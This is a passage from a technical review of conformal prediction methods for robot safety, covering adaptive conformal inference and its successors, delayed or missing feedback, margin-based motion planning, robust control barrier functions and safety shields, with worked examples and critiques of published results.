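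Covering every class takes many more labels. Han and colleagues give a method whose thresholds cover all K classes at once with a chosen confidence of 1 − δ. For a finite threshold, each class needs at least

m = ⌈log(δ/(2K))/log(1−α)⌉

labels. The formula comes from the chance that all m scores fall below the true 1 − α quantile, which is (1−α)ᵐ. If they do, even the largest score is too low a threshold. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, m is 74, or 4,440 labels in total. For ten classes, m is 57.

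These are the minimum numbers of labels, and the resulting sets can be very large. In the 60-action experiment, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class thresholds, and 149 gave sets 2.25 times as large. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

Ordinary per-class thresholds need fewer labels but lack this joint guarantee. With 19 new labels per class, they covered the weakest tenth of classes 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the old per-class thresholds. The new thresholds surpassed the old ones at about 42 labels per class.

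Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if the engineer chooses images to label at random. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest, Han and colleagues drew an average of 91 labels per class. About 59% of the thresholds were still infinite because those classes had received too few labels.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses new labels to find the inputs on which the old classifier fails. The method splits the labelled images into two parts. It uses the first to train an "audit" model that predicts whether the classifier's answer is right, and the second to calibrate the prediction sets. Because the calibration images come from the new conditions, average coverage meets the target even if the audit model is poor.

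One version uses the audit model to correct the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the corrected probabilities are 70% for a tumour and 30% for no tumour. Another version groups the images by the audit model's estimate and uses the method of Gibbs and colleagues to guarantee coverage within each group.

That guarantee applies to the groups as the audit model defines them. For the images on which the classifier is truly unreliable, coverage can fall by up to

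(1 + α) × (fraction of all images in the wrong group)/(fraction of images that are truly unreliable).

If 10% of images are unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all images in the wrong group, coverage for the unreliable images can fall by 1.1 × 0.02/0.10, or 22 percentage points. With a 90% target, their guaranteed coverage is then only 68%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 2,000 labelled images of tissue samples, 90% from the hospital where the classifier was trained and 10% from another. Ordinary recalibration reached 90% coverage on average, but coverage was well below 90% on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audit improved coverage on those images without making the prediction sets much larger overall. Retraining the classifier on the new labels made the sets too large. A robot that moves entirely to a new site faces a larger change than this mixture.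 Zhou and colleagues also warn that a good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, especially since some must be kept for calibration.

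## Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

A robot can often check a prediction shortly after making it. A warehouse robot that estimates the distance to an obstacle can measure it more accurately from closer up, and a robot that predicts a pedestrian's path can observe a second later where the pedestrian went. The robot can use this feedback to adjust its threshold, widening its margins after a miss and narrowing them after a success. It doesn't need to know how the distribution has shifted, but the guarantee applies to the miss rate over many steps, not to the next prediction.

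### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule of this kind, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). The engineer still chooses a target miscoverage level α, but the robot computes its threshold from a working level αₜ that changes at every step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set at step t missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working level by γ(1−α), so the next threshold is a higher quantile of the calibration scores, while a hit raises the level by γα. With α = 0.1, nine hits cancel one miss.

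Suppose the distance network's errors on the calibration data had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the target coverage is 90%, and γ is 0.05. The robot then drives into a dim hall, where the network's errors grow.

| Step | Working level αₜ | Margin | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 16.4 cm | 6 cm | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 16.2 cm | 12 cm | Hit |
| 3 | 0.110 | 16.0 cm | 21 cm | Miss |
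| 4 | 0.065 | 18.5 cm | 9 cm | Hit |
| 5 | 0.070 | 18.1 cm | 24 cm | Miss |
| 6 | 0.025 | 22.4 cm | 17 cm | Hit |
| 7 | 0.030 | 21.7 cm | 30 cm | Miss |
| 8 | −0.015 | Unbounded | 11 cm | Hit |
| 9 | −0.010 | Unbounded | 26 cm | Hit |
| 10 | −0.005 | Unbounded | 8 cm | Hit |

A fixed margin of 16.4 cm would have missed five times, and ACI missed three times. But the third miss pushed the working level below zero, so the prediction set contained every possible distance until step 12, when the margin became finite again at 28 cm.

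### Why the long-run miss rate is right

Let M be the number of misses in T steps, and α′ the working level afterwards. Every step adds γα to the working level and every miss subtracts γ, so

α′ = α₁ + γ(αT − M), and therefore M/T − α = (α₁ − α′)/(γT).

In the table, the miss rate is 0.3, which exceeds the target by 0.2. The right-hand side is also 0.2, since (0.1 − 0)/(0.05 × 10) = 0.2.

The working level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next step is a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level falls. No update changes the level by as much as γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1+γ. This gives the bound

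|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The argument requires no assumption about the data, so the bound holds for correlated video frames, a first snowfall and shifts that the robot's own movements cause. With γ = 0.01 and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.091 after 1,000 steps and 0.0091 after 10,000.

Most of that gap covers miss rates below the target. By the same argument, the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is only 0.011 after 1,000 steps. The robot can therefore miss at most 111 times in 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten predictions per second.

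Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of share prices, with γ = 0.005 and a 90% target. They show results for four of the 12 shares they examined, which they chose because a fixed working level clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

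### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

A useless rule can meet the same guarantee. If a robot returns the set of all possible distances nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, its coverage is 90%, regardless of what its camera records.

The misses can also come all in a row, even when the miss rate over 1,000 steps is exactly 10%. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the robot waits for 90 seconds in front of a wall whose distance it estimates almost perfectly. The 900 hits raise the working level from 0.1 to 1.0 and shrink the margin to almost nothing. When the robot then sets off, all its errors exceed 16.4 cm, and it misses 100 times over the next ten seconds, until the working level is back at 0.1.

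A larger step size shortens such a run. With γ = 0.05, the working level falls from 1.0 to 0.1 in 20 misses. But starting from 0.1, three misses in a row make the set infinite, compared with 12 for γ = 0.01 and 23 for γ = 0.005. Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size is larger when conditions change faster, but the engineer rarely knows the rate of change in advance.

### Successors to ACI

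To avoid choosing a single step size, Gibbs and Candès run copies of ACI with different step sizes in parallel in their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). They average the copies' working levels, giving more weight to the copies that have performed best. Their new result on short-term coverage drops three requirements of their earlier one: a known size of shift, data from a hidden Markov model (a process driven by an unobserved changing state), and a prediction model that is never retrained.

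SAOCP, a 2023 method by Aadyot Bhatnagar and colleagues, starts a new copy at every step and gives each copy a limited lifetime, so some copies have learned only from recent data. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists a version in which the lifetime is a constant times the largest power of two that divides the starting step. If the constant is 8, the copy that starts at step 12 runs for 32 steps and the one that starts at step 13 runs for 8.

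Other successors deal with the infinite sets. Quantile tracking, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani introduced in 2023 as part of conformal PID control, updates the threshold q itself instead of a working level:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(errₜ − α).

With γ = 2 cm, a miss widens the margin by 1.8 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.2 cm. On the ten errors in the table, this rule produces four misses instead of three, but the margin never exceeds 22.6 cm.

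Finite margins weaken the guarantee because it may take many misses for the margin to catch up with very large errors. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) quotes a theorem that if no score can exceed B, the miss rate after T steps differs from α by at most (B + γ)/(γT). With B = 5 m and γ = 2 cm, the bound is 0.25 after 1,000 steps.

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three parts of a standard industrial controller. Quantile tracking is the proportional part. The integral part adds a term that grows as excess misses accumulate, and the third part forecasts the next scores. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use the first two parts to put margins around predicted pedestrian positions. Their integral term is

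K · tan(G · log(t+1)/(C(t+1))),

where G is the number of misses so far minus the number allowed, and K and C are constants. The margin becomes infinite once the expression inside the tangent reaches π/2, and the proof of coverage relies on this. The infinite sets are therefore rarer than with ACI but still possible. The guarantee also tightens slowly. With C = 1, the miss rate may exceed its target by up to 0.23 after 1,000 steps and 0.17 after 10,000.

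With a fixed step size, the threshold keeps moving up and down even if conditions never change. In 2024, Angelopoulos, Rina Foygel Barber and Stephen Bates proposed shrinking the steps over time so that the threshold can settle. If the steps start at γ₁ and never grow, the bound becomes (B + γ₁)/(γT), where γ is now the latest step size. The bound still goes to zero as T grows if the step size at time t is γ₁/√t.

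However, a robot with shrinking step sizes reacts slowly to a late shift. With γ₁ = 2 cm, a miss at step 10,000 widens the margin by 0.018 cm. If the spread of the errors then doubles, the margin must grow from 16.4 to 32.9 cm, which takes more than 900 misses.

### When the truth arrives late or not at all

A robot can check a ten-step forecast of a pedestrian's position only after those ten steps have passed. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) keep a separate working level for each forecast horizon and update it using the forecasts for the current step. At step 100, for example, the robot checks the ten-step forecast from step 90 and the one-step forecast from step 99. The long-range margins therefore react later to a sudden change than the short-range ones. The coverage theorem applies only to one-step forecasts.

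Missing labels are a harder problem. If the robot observes the truth with a known probability pₜ, Zhao and colleagues update the threshold only when it does, and divide the step by pₜ:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α) if the truth is observed, and qₜ₊₁ = qₜ if not.

On average over whether the truth is observed, this update equals the ordinary one. With γ = 2 cm and pₜ = 0.1, an observed miss widens the margin by 18 cm and an observed hit narrows it by 2 cm, so the threshold fluctuates much more. Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on share prices with 10% of the labels. A large step size gave very wide intervals, while smaller ones gave tight intervals with the desired coverage.

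Zhao and colleagues' coverage bound can hold only on average over which labels the robot happens to see, though they state it as if it held on every run. If the robot happens to see none of the labels that would reveal a miss, the threshold never rises on that run. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) accordingly describes the result as a guarantee of expected coverage. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge to this kind of update while keeping long-term coverage.

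The probability pₜ may depend on the input and on past steps, but not on whether the current prediction set missed the true value. Robots can easily violate this condition. A robot that tracks a pedestrian sees where the pedestrian went, but a robot that never detects an obstacle may pass by without learning of the mistake.

If the robot records an unnoticed miss as a hit, the feedback is wrong rather than absent. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies this problem. ACI and quantile tracking bring the recorded miss rate to α, so if α is 10% and the robot notices only half of its misses, the real miss rate is 20%.

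Other work changes how the robot gets its labels. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) assumes that the system sees the true label only if the prediction set contains it. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the system sees the true label only when it declines to predict and asks for the label instead, as a robot might when it stops to inspect an object.

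A robot can also ask a person for the true label. Zhao and colleagues use their rule in ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn by imitating an expert. The true label is the action the expert would take, and the robot asks for help when the interval around its planned action becomes too wide.

After several episodes of a simulated task, the expert changed where a cup should go. The expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with a method that measures disagreement between several networks. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action up to 40% of the time when the goal changed and about 20% later, compared with 100% and 40% for the other method.

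Zhao and colleagues also tested ConformalDAgger on a seven-joint arm that wipes a line off a whiteboard. When the expert switched from straight strokes to zigzags, the robot asked for more help and, after retraining, produced clearer zigzags than it did with two of the three alternative methods. They do not report interval coverage for this test.

### Planning around moving agents

Dixit and colleagues use ACI's margins in model predictive control, which replans the path at every step. At each future step, the path's distance from the obstacle's predicted position must be at least the safe distance plus the current margin for that horizon. If the planner finds such a path at every step, the average probability of keeping a safe distance is at least 1 − α, minus a term that shrinks with time.

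An infinite margin would leave the planner with no path. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the margin at the largest physically possible error, given how fast an obstacle can accelerate. The guarantee still holds if this limit is correct, because a set that wide always contains the obstacle's true position.

Experiments tested the method on a simulated drone that dodges a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. They used ten step sizes at once and compared ACI's margins with those from a bootstrap (a resampling method) and from an extended Kalman filter, which assumes normally distributed errors.

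| Source of the margins | α | Runs in which the planner found a path | Frisbee avoided in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 2.5% | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| Bootstrap | 2.5% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Kalman filter | 2.5% | 97.1% | 100% |
| ACI | 5% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Bootstrap | 5% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Kalman filter | 5% | 97.6% | 100% |

With ACI at α = 2.5%, the drone's closest distance to the frisbee was on average about half that with the Kalman filter and a fifth that with the bootstrap. Dixit and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the drone makes smaller detours. But the planner failed to find a path in 16% to 19% of the runs with ACI, and the guarantee does not apply to those runs. The team attributes the failures to sudden changes in the margins when the step size is too large.

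*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) switches to adaptive margins only if a statistical test rejects exchangeability between the calibration scores and the first scores from deployment.

To keep the planner from getting stuck, Guo and colleagues treat the margins as penalties when computing a path, then check whether the path satisfies them. If it fails, the robot tries a list of simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning, and brakes if none passes.

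The fraction of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone is then at most the sum of four terms: the target miss rate, the slowly shrinking term from the integral rule, the fraction of steps in which the robot fails to track a nearby pedestrian, and the fraction in which no action passes the check. The bound accounts for tracking failures but does not limit how often they occur, and Guo and colleagues do not report either of the last two fractions.

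They compared several threshold rules in simulation, with eight pedestrians walking in random directions.

| Threshold rule | Reached the goal in time | Runs with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Quantile tracking | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| Quantile tracking with the integral term | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

ACI's margins repeatedly became infinite, which left the planner without a path. Quantile tracking solved this almost as well without the integral term as with it. The collision rates are weak evidence of which rule is safest. If Guo and colleagues used ten runs per method, as in their main comparison, the difference between 10% and 20% is a single run. They also tested the system on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera, but report no success or collision rates.

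### Tuning the robot's caution directly

A prediction error matters only if it affects what the robot does. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore do without prediction sets and adjust the robot's behaviour directly. The engineer picks a setting λ, where a larger value means bolder actions, and a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 that the robot can observe after acting. To keep the average loss near a limit ε, the robot uses the update

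λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where η is the step size. In one simulation, λ is the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picks up items, and the loss is the fraction of failed grasps. With a limit of 5% and η = 0.1, a step with 20% failures lowers the speed by 0.015 and a step without failures raises it by 0.005.

The proof resembles that of ACI but needs an assumption about the robot. A prediction set can always include every answer, whereas a robot may have no action that is certain to be safe. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a cautious setting λ_safe such that if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is within the limit. This allows for a robot that needs several steps to brake or turn. After t ≥ K steps, if λ does not start too far below λ_safe, the average loss is at most

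ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Suppose the belt starts at speed 0.5, a stopped belt is safe, and K is 1. With η = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps is 5.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points above the 5% limit.

In the simulation, a grasp at speed λ failed with probability 0.2λ, so the highest speed within the 5% failure limit was 0.25. The robot started without this information, but over 1,000 runs it performed as well as a controller that had it. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the limit. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the same update to several robots that receive the ground truth after a delay.

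Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a busy square among pedestrians taken from a recorded video. Here the setting controls how strongly the planner avoids people, and the goal is to keep an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
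| ACI prediction sets | 24.7 to 26.7 s | Yes | 0.79 to 0.80 m | 4.6 to 4.8 m |
| Direct tuning, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Direct tuning, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 s | No | 1.12 to 1.27 m | 3.6 to 4.0 m |
| Constant strong avoidance | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

Direct tuning was faster than adaptive conformal inference (ACI) because it ignored errors that did not affect the robot's path. ACI widened its prediction sets after a distant pedestrian was mispredicted, and the wider sets blocked the robot. Pedestrians then sometimes walked into the stationary robot.

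However, the guarantee does not explain the lack of collisions. Every planner in the table kept an average distance of more than 2 m, including the one not designed to avoid people. Direct tuning with a large step size probably worked because it quickly made the robot more cautious when someone came near. The results also come from a single scene with one start and one goal. A loss that counts each approach closer than 1 m would make the guarantee more relevant to safety.

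Conformal policy learning, which Huang Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead feeds the adaptive threshold into the robot's control policy. A high threshold means recent predictions have been poor, so the robot can switch from a fast policy to a cautious one, or learn by trial and error how to respond. Huang's team tested the approach in simulated driving and on a four-legged robot.

### Feedback from a learned model

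In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) get feedback at every step by comparing the outputs of two of the robot's own networks. The world model predicts the next latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene, and the encoder computes that state from the camera images when they arrive. The nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and computed states. ACI uses past scores to set a radius around the next predicted state, and the robot judges a proposed action by the most dangerous state it finds within that radius. If that state is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over.

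This needs no labels, but the encoder's output is only an estimate of the truth. If an obstacle is invisible to the cameras, the two networks' outputs can match while both are wrong.

Cao and Bansal tested the method on a robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. They replayed 120 recorded motions, half of which ended in failure, with each of four safety methods. In some replays, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, and in others the world model received images ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) old. With these delayed images, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as the ACI method. In a simulated task with altered timing or delayed images, one alternative had fewer failures than the ACI method, but it often left the robot stuck.

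Each step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 to 18 for the alternatives, but that was still fast enough for the arm, which runs at 15 steps per second.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because states far from the prediction may not correspond to any real scene. A capped set can keep missing, unlike an infinite one, so ACI's guarantee no longer applies on its own. They choose the cap from 30 calibration runs and prove a combined guarantee for new runs that are exchangeable with them. With the settings for the arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the score exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time. They acknowledge that the backup policy's actions can break exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no similar actions, and that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

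## Using the error sets in planners and safety filters

A planner can allow for a position error by enlarging each obstacle. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 m away from a pallet, and its estimate of the pallet's position may be off by up to 0.3 m. If the planner keeps the robot 0.8 m from the estimated position, the true distance is at least 0.5 m whenever the error is no more than 0.3 m. A safety filter, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out, can use the error set by accepting only actions that are safe for every state in it. It is harder to extend the guarantee from one moment to a whole run, and to make sure that the robot always has a safe action.

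### Keeping clear of predicted positions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction*, derive the constraint for a robot that moves among pedestrians. They write the safety requirement as c(x, y) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's state and y the pedestrians' positions. To keep a clearance of 0.5 m, c is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m. Suppose c changes by at most L for each metre that the positions change, and the predicted positions ŷ are within a threshold C of the true ones. Then

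c(x, y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L·C,

so the robot is safe if the planner enforces c(x, ŷ) ≥ L·C. For a clearance, L is 1, and the constraint simply enlarges each person by C.

The planner uses model predictive control, so the robot carries out only the first action of each path before the planner computes a new one. The thresholds are larger for predictions further ahead because those predictions are less accurate. The safety proof uses only the one-step thresholds, since every action the robot carries out has passed a check against a one-step prediction. The longer-range thresholds affect only which path the planner chooses.

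### Spreading the risk over a run

A guarantee for one step does not extend to a whole run, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted risk equally among the steps and add up the error rates, as the Bonferroni correction does for the sides of a bounding box. If a run has 100 steps and a total risk of 10%, each step gets an error rate of 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration examples. Each example is a whole recorded trajectory, because a trajectory supplies only one score for any given step. At ten steps per second, those 100 steps last ten seconds, and a one-minute run with the same total risk would need at least 5,999 trajectories.

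An engineer can avoid the split by scoring each trajectory by its largest scaled error, as Rahaman and colleagues do, following work by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues. Nine trajectories are then enough for a 10% risk. Without the scaling, the long-range errors would also set the margin for the short-range predictions.

The worst-error score gives a noticeably smaller margin than splitting the risk across steps only if errors tend to occur together. Suppose the sideways error in a person's predicted position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 35 cm at each of 100 steps. Splitting a 10% risk equally across the steps gives a margin of 1.15 m. The worst-error score gives almost the same margin if the errors are independent, but only 0.58 m if the error is the same at every step.

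This difference can determine whether a robot is able to pass someone. Suppose a person stands in a corridor 2.4 m wide, with their centre 0.4 m from one wall, and the person and the robot each have a radius of 0.3 m. The robot's centre must stay between 1.0 m and 2.1 m from that wall, which leaves a band 1.1 m wide. A margin of 0.58 m leaves room to pass, but a margin of 1.15 m blocks the corridor.

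Real errors lie between these extremes. Tonkens, Sun and colleagues, in *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments*, use copulas to model how errors are correlated over time, to make long plans less cautious. *Perceive With Confidence* avoids the split by scoring whole environments. Adaptive planners, such as the one by Dixit and colleagues, bound only the average error rate over time.

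Lindemann and colleagues first tested their planner on three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and a total risk of 5%. Each threshold was therefore the fifth largest of 2,000 scores. The regions predicted at the start contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, above the guaranteed 95%. The surplus suggests that errors at different steps often coincided. Replanning at every step reduced the average value of the planner's objective, which penalizes high speed, from 414 to 367.

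In a second test, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at a junction with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. They say that this confirms their theorem, but the controller they tested did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not explain the result. Each run had 60 steps, but they divided the 5% risk among 30 because they had few calibration trajectories. At that risk per step, the total over 60 steps is 10%, which lowers the guarantee to 90%. For each look-ahead, they also used the smallest threshold from any point in the run. Finally, because their simplified model of the car did not match CARLA's, they added slack variables, which let the planner violate a constraint with a penalty.

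The theorem also assumes that the robot knows every pedestrian's current position. The thresholds cover errors in predicting movement, so they do not account for pedestrians the detector has missed.

### Barrier functions with an uncertain state

Safety filters often use a control barrier function h(x), which is non-negative when the state x is safe. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −c·h(x),

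where c is now a positive constant. With c = 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and may not fall at all when it is zero. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's.

A robot with a camera has only an estimate x̂ of its state, so the filter could accept an action that is unsafe in the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this error. They consider systems in which the rate of change of h is A(x) + B(x)·u, where u is the control input. The filter then has to ensure that

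A(x) + B(x)·u + c·h(x) ≥ 0

for every state x within a distance ε of the estimate. Checking all these states one by one is impossible, so Dean and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Suppose that A, B and c·h change by at most L_A, L_B and L_h per unit of state error. Moving from the estimate to the true state can then lower the left side by at most ε(L_A + L_h + L_B·|u|). The action is safe for the whole error set if

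A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u + c·h(x̂) ≥ ε(L_A + L_h + L_B·|u|).

The condition remains convex in u, so the robot can solve for the best action quickly. Because of the |u| term, a strong command needs a larger margin if its effect depends on the uncertain state.

For example, suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at up to 2 m/s², and must stop at least 0.5 m from the wall. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 2), which is 1 m at 2 m/s. A suitable barrier function is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m minus the braking distance. At this speed and with acceleration a, it changes at a rate of −2 − a. With c = 1 per second, the condition for a known position is therefore

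a ≤ h − 2.

Suppose the position estimate may be off by up to 0.3 m, while the speed is known exactly. The terms A and B do not depend on position, so L_A and L_B are zero. The barrier function changes by one metre for each metre of position, so L_h is 1 and the extra margin is 0.3. The condition becomes a ≤ h(x̂) − 2.3. The table shows the highest acceleration the filter allows at 2 m/s. Negative numbers mean braking.

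| Estimated distance | h at the estimate | Limit without a position error | Limit with a 0.3 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.5 m | +0.5 m/s² | +0.2 m/s² |
| 3.5 m | 2.0 m | 0 | −0.3 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 1.0 m | −1.0 m/s² | −1.3 m/s² |
| 1.8 m | 0.3 m | −1.7 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |
| 1.6 m | 0.1 m | −1.9 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² (impossible) |

In the last row, the true distance could be 1.3 m, which is less than the 1.5 m the robot needs, so no action is safe for every state in the error set. A robot that has always obeyed the filter can still end up here, because its estimate can drop by 0.6 m if an overestimate of 0.3 m is followed by an equal underestimate. If the error bound has held so far, the true distance is still sufficient and full braking will keep the robot safe. But the engineer must program full braking separately, since the filter's condition has no solution.

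Dean and colleagues also calculate how large the state error can be before the condition becomes impossible to meet. Their formula allows control inputs of any size, so it does not account for the limited strength of real brakes.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that has to keep its tilt within limits. In one simulation, the measured tilt was off by a constant 0.2. In another, a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the tilt and position. In both, the Segway left the safe set with a standard filter and stayed inside with the robust one. The largest error in the robust run with camera images was 0.201, above the assumed bound of 0.2. The theorem requires a bound that always holds, so it did not strictly apply to that run. Such a bound is hard to establish for a neural network.

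### A laser-guided car in a corridor

Conformal prediction can supply a bound that holds with a chosen probability. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues combine such a bound with Dean and colleagues' filter. They simulate a small racing car that must drive along a 1.5 m wide corridor and around a corner. A neural network estimates the car's position and heading from 64 noisy laser distance measurements.

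Yang and colleagues calibrate the estimate as follows.

1. Lay a grid over all the states in which the car will operate, so that every state is within a distance r of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, simulate repeated noisy scans, measure the network's errors, and compute the conformal threshold.
3. Take the largest threshold on the grid and add (L_p·L_q + 1)·r to cover the states between grid points. Here L_p limits how fast the laser scan changes with the car's state, and L_q limits how fast the network's estimate changes with the scan.

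If L_p·L_q is 9 and r is 0.01, for example, the extra term is 0.1.

The resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − α at every fixed state in the workspace, which is a much stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over states. This is possible despite the impossibility results for conditional coverage because the simulator can repeat measurements at the same state and the Lipschitz constants limit the differences between neighbouring states. The car can therefore choose its own route without invalidating the bound. The drawbacks are that the least accurate grid point sets the margin everywhere and that halving the grid spacing in three dimensions takes eight times as many points.

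Some of the assumptions are hard to satisfy with real sensors. A laser ray that just misses a corner hits the wall behind it, so a small change in position can cause a large jump in the scan. The proof also compares neighbouring states under the same noise, although the paper allows the noise distribution to vary with the state. Yang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling, which can miss the largest value.

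The margin has to cover the car's movement between measurements as well as the estimation error. With α = 0.25, the error bound was 0.34, and Yang and colleagues set the total margin to 0.35. The remaining 0.01 allows the car to move only 1 cm before the next update, a distance it covers in 7 milliseconds at its top speed of about 1.4 m/s.

In 100 simulated 30-second runs, the car stayed safe in 93% of runs with the robust filter and 16% with a standard one. The error bound also held, since 75% of the errors during the runs were below 0.32.

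However, the guaranteed probability of safety is far below the car's 93%. Yang and colleagues prove that this probability is at least (1 − α)ᵐ for m updates, provided that earlier errors do not make later ones more likely. For 30 updates, the bound is 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. At 7 milliseconds per update, a run has more than 4,200 updates, so the bound is practically zero. The car did much better because one large error rarely causes a collision. The error may point away from the wall, and the next measurement can correct it.

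Guaranteeing 90% safety over 4,200 updates would require about 40,000 simulated scans at every grid point, whereas Yang and colleagues used 12,500 calibration examples in total. A slower controller would make fewer updates but need a larger margin for movement between them, which the narrow corridor may not allow.

### Shields for discrete states

If a robot has a limited number of states and actions, a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. A safety filter built this way is called a shield. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply a shield to an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Their simulation uses a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They divide the aircraft's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The aircraft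 can go left, right or straight ahead.

For each state and action, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next few steps, assuming perfect perception from then on. The shield allows the action if this probability is below a limit. A camera network then provides a conformal set of possible states, and the shield allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. If the set contains one state where the aircraft must turn left and another where it must turn right, the shield allows no action.

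Scarbro and colleagues compared coverage targets of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher targets led to fewer failures but larger sets, so the aircraft got stuck more often. Compared with a shield that trusted the network's single best answer, the aircraft was more likely to complete its run at the 95% target but less likely at the higher targets, because it usually got stuck. They calculated these results from a model of the camera network's errors, based on about 825 test images. That is an average of 55 per state, too few to reliably measure a 0.5% error rate in each state.

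Scarbro and colleagues leave a formal proof of the conformal shield's safety to future work. They calibrated on images from random positions, but the shield influences which positions the aircraft reaches. Even with perfect perception, their guarantee for a whole run can be weak. If the shield allows a 10% risk and the aircraft never gets stuck, they prove only that the probability of failure within 30 steps is at most 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

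A shield can also enforce rules about behavior over time. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It gives each trajectory a score that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if the trajectory breaks it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses this logic to control the engine of a simulated F-16. The rule requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target during the last ten seconds of a one-minute run.

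A learned policy proposes a throttle setting. The shield predicts the airspeed over the next six steps, adds a conformal margin with α = 0.3, and calculates the worst value of the rule within that margin. It chooses a setting that keeps this worst value positive or, if none does, the setting that makes it highest.

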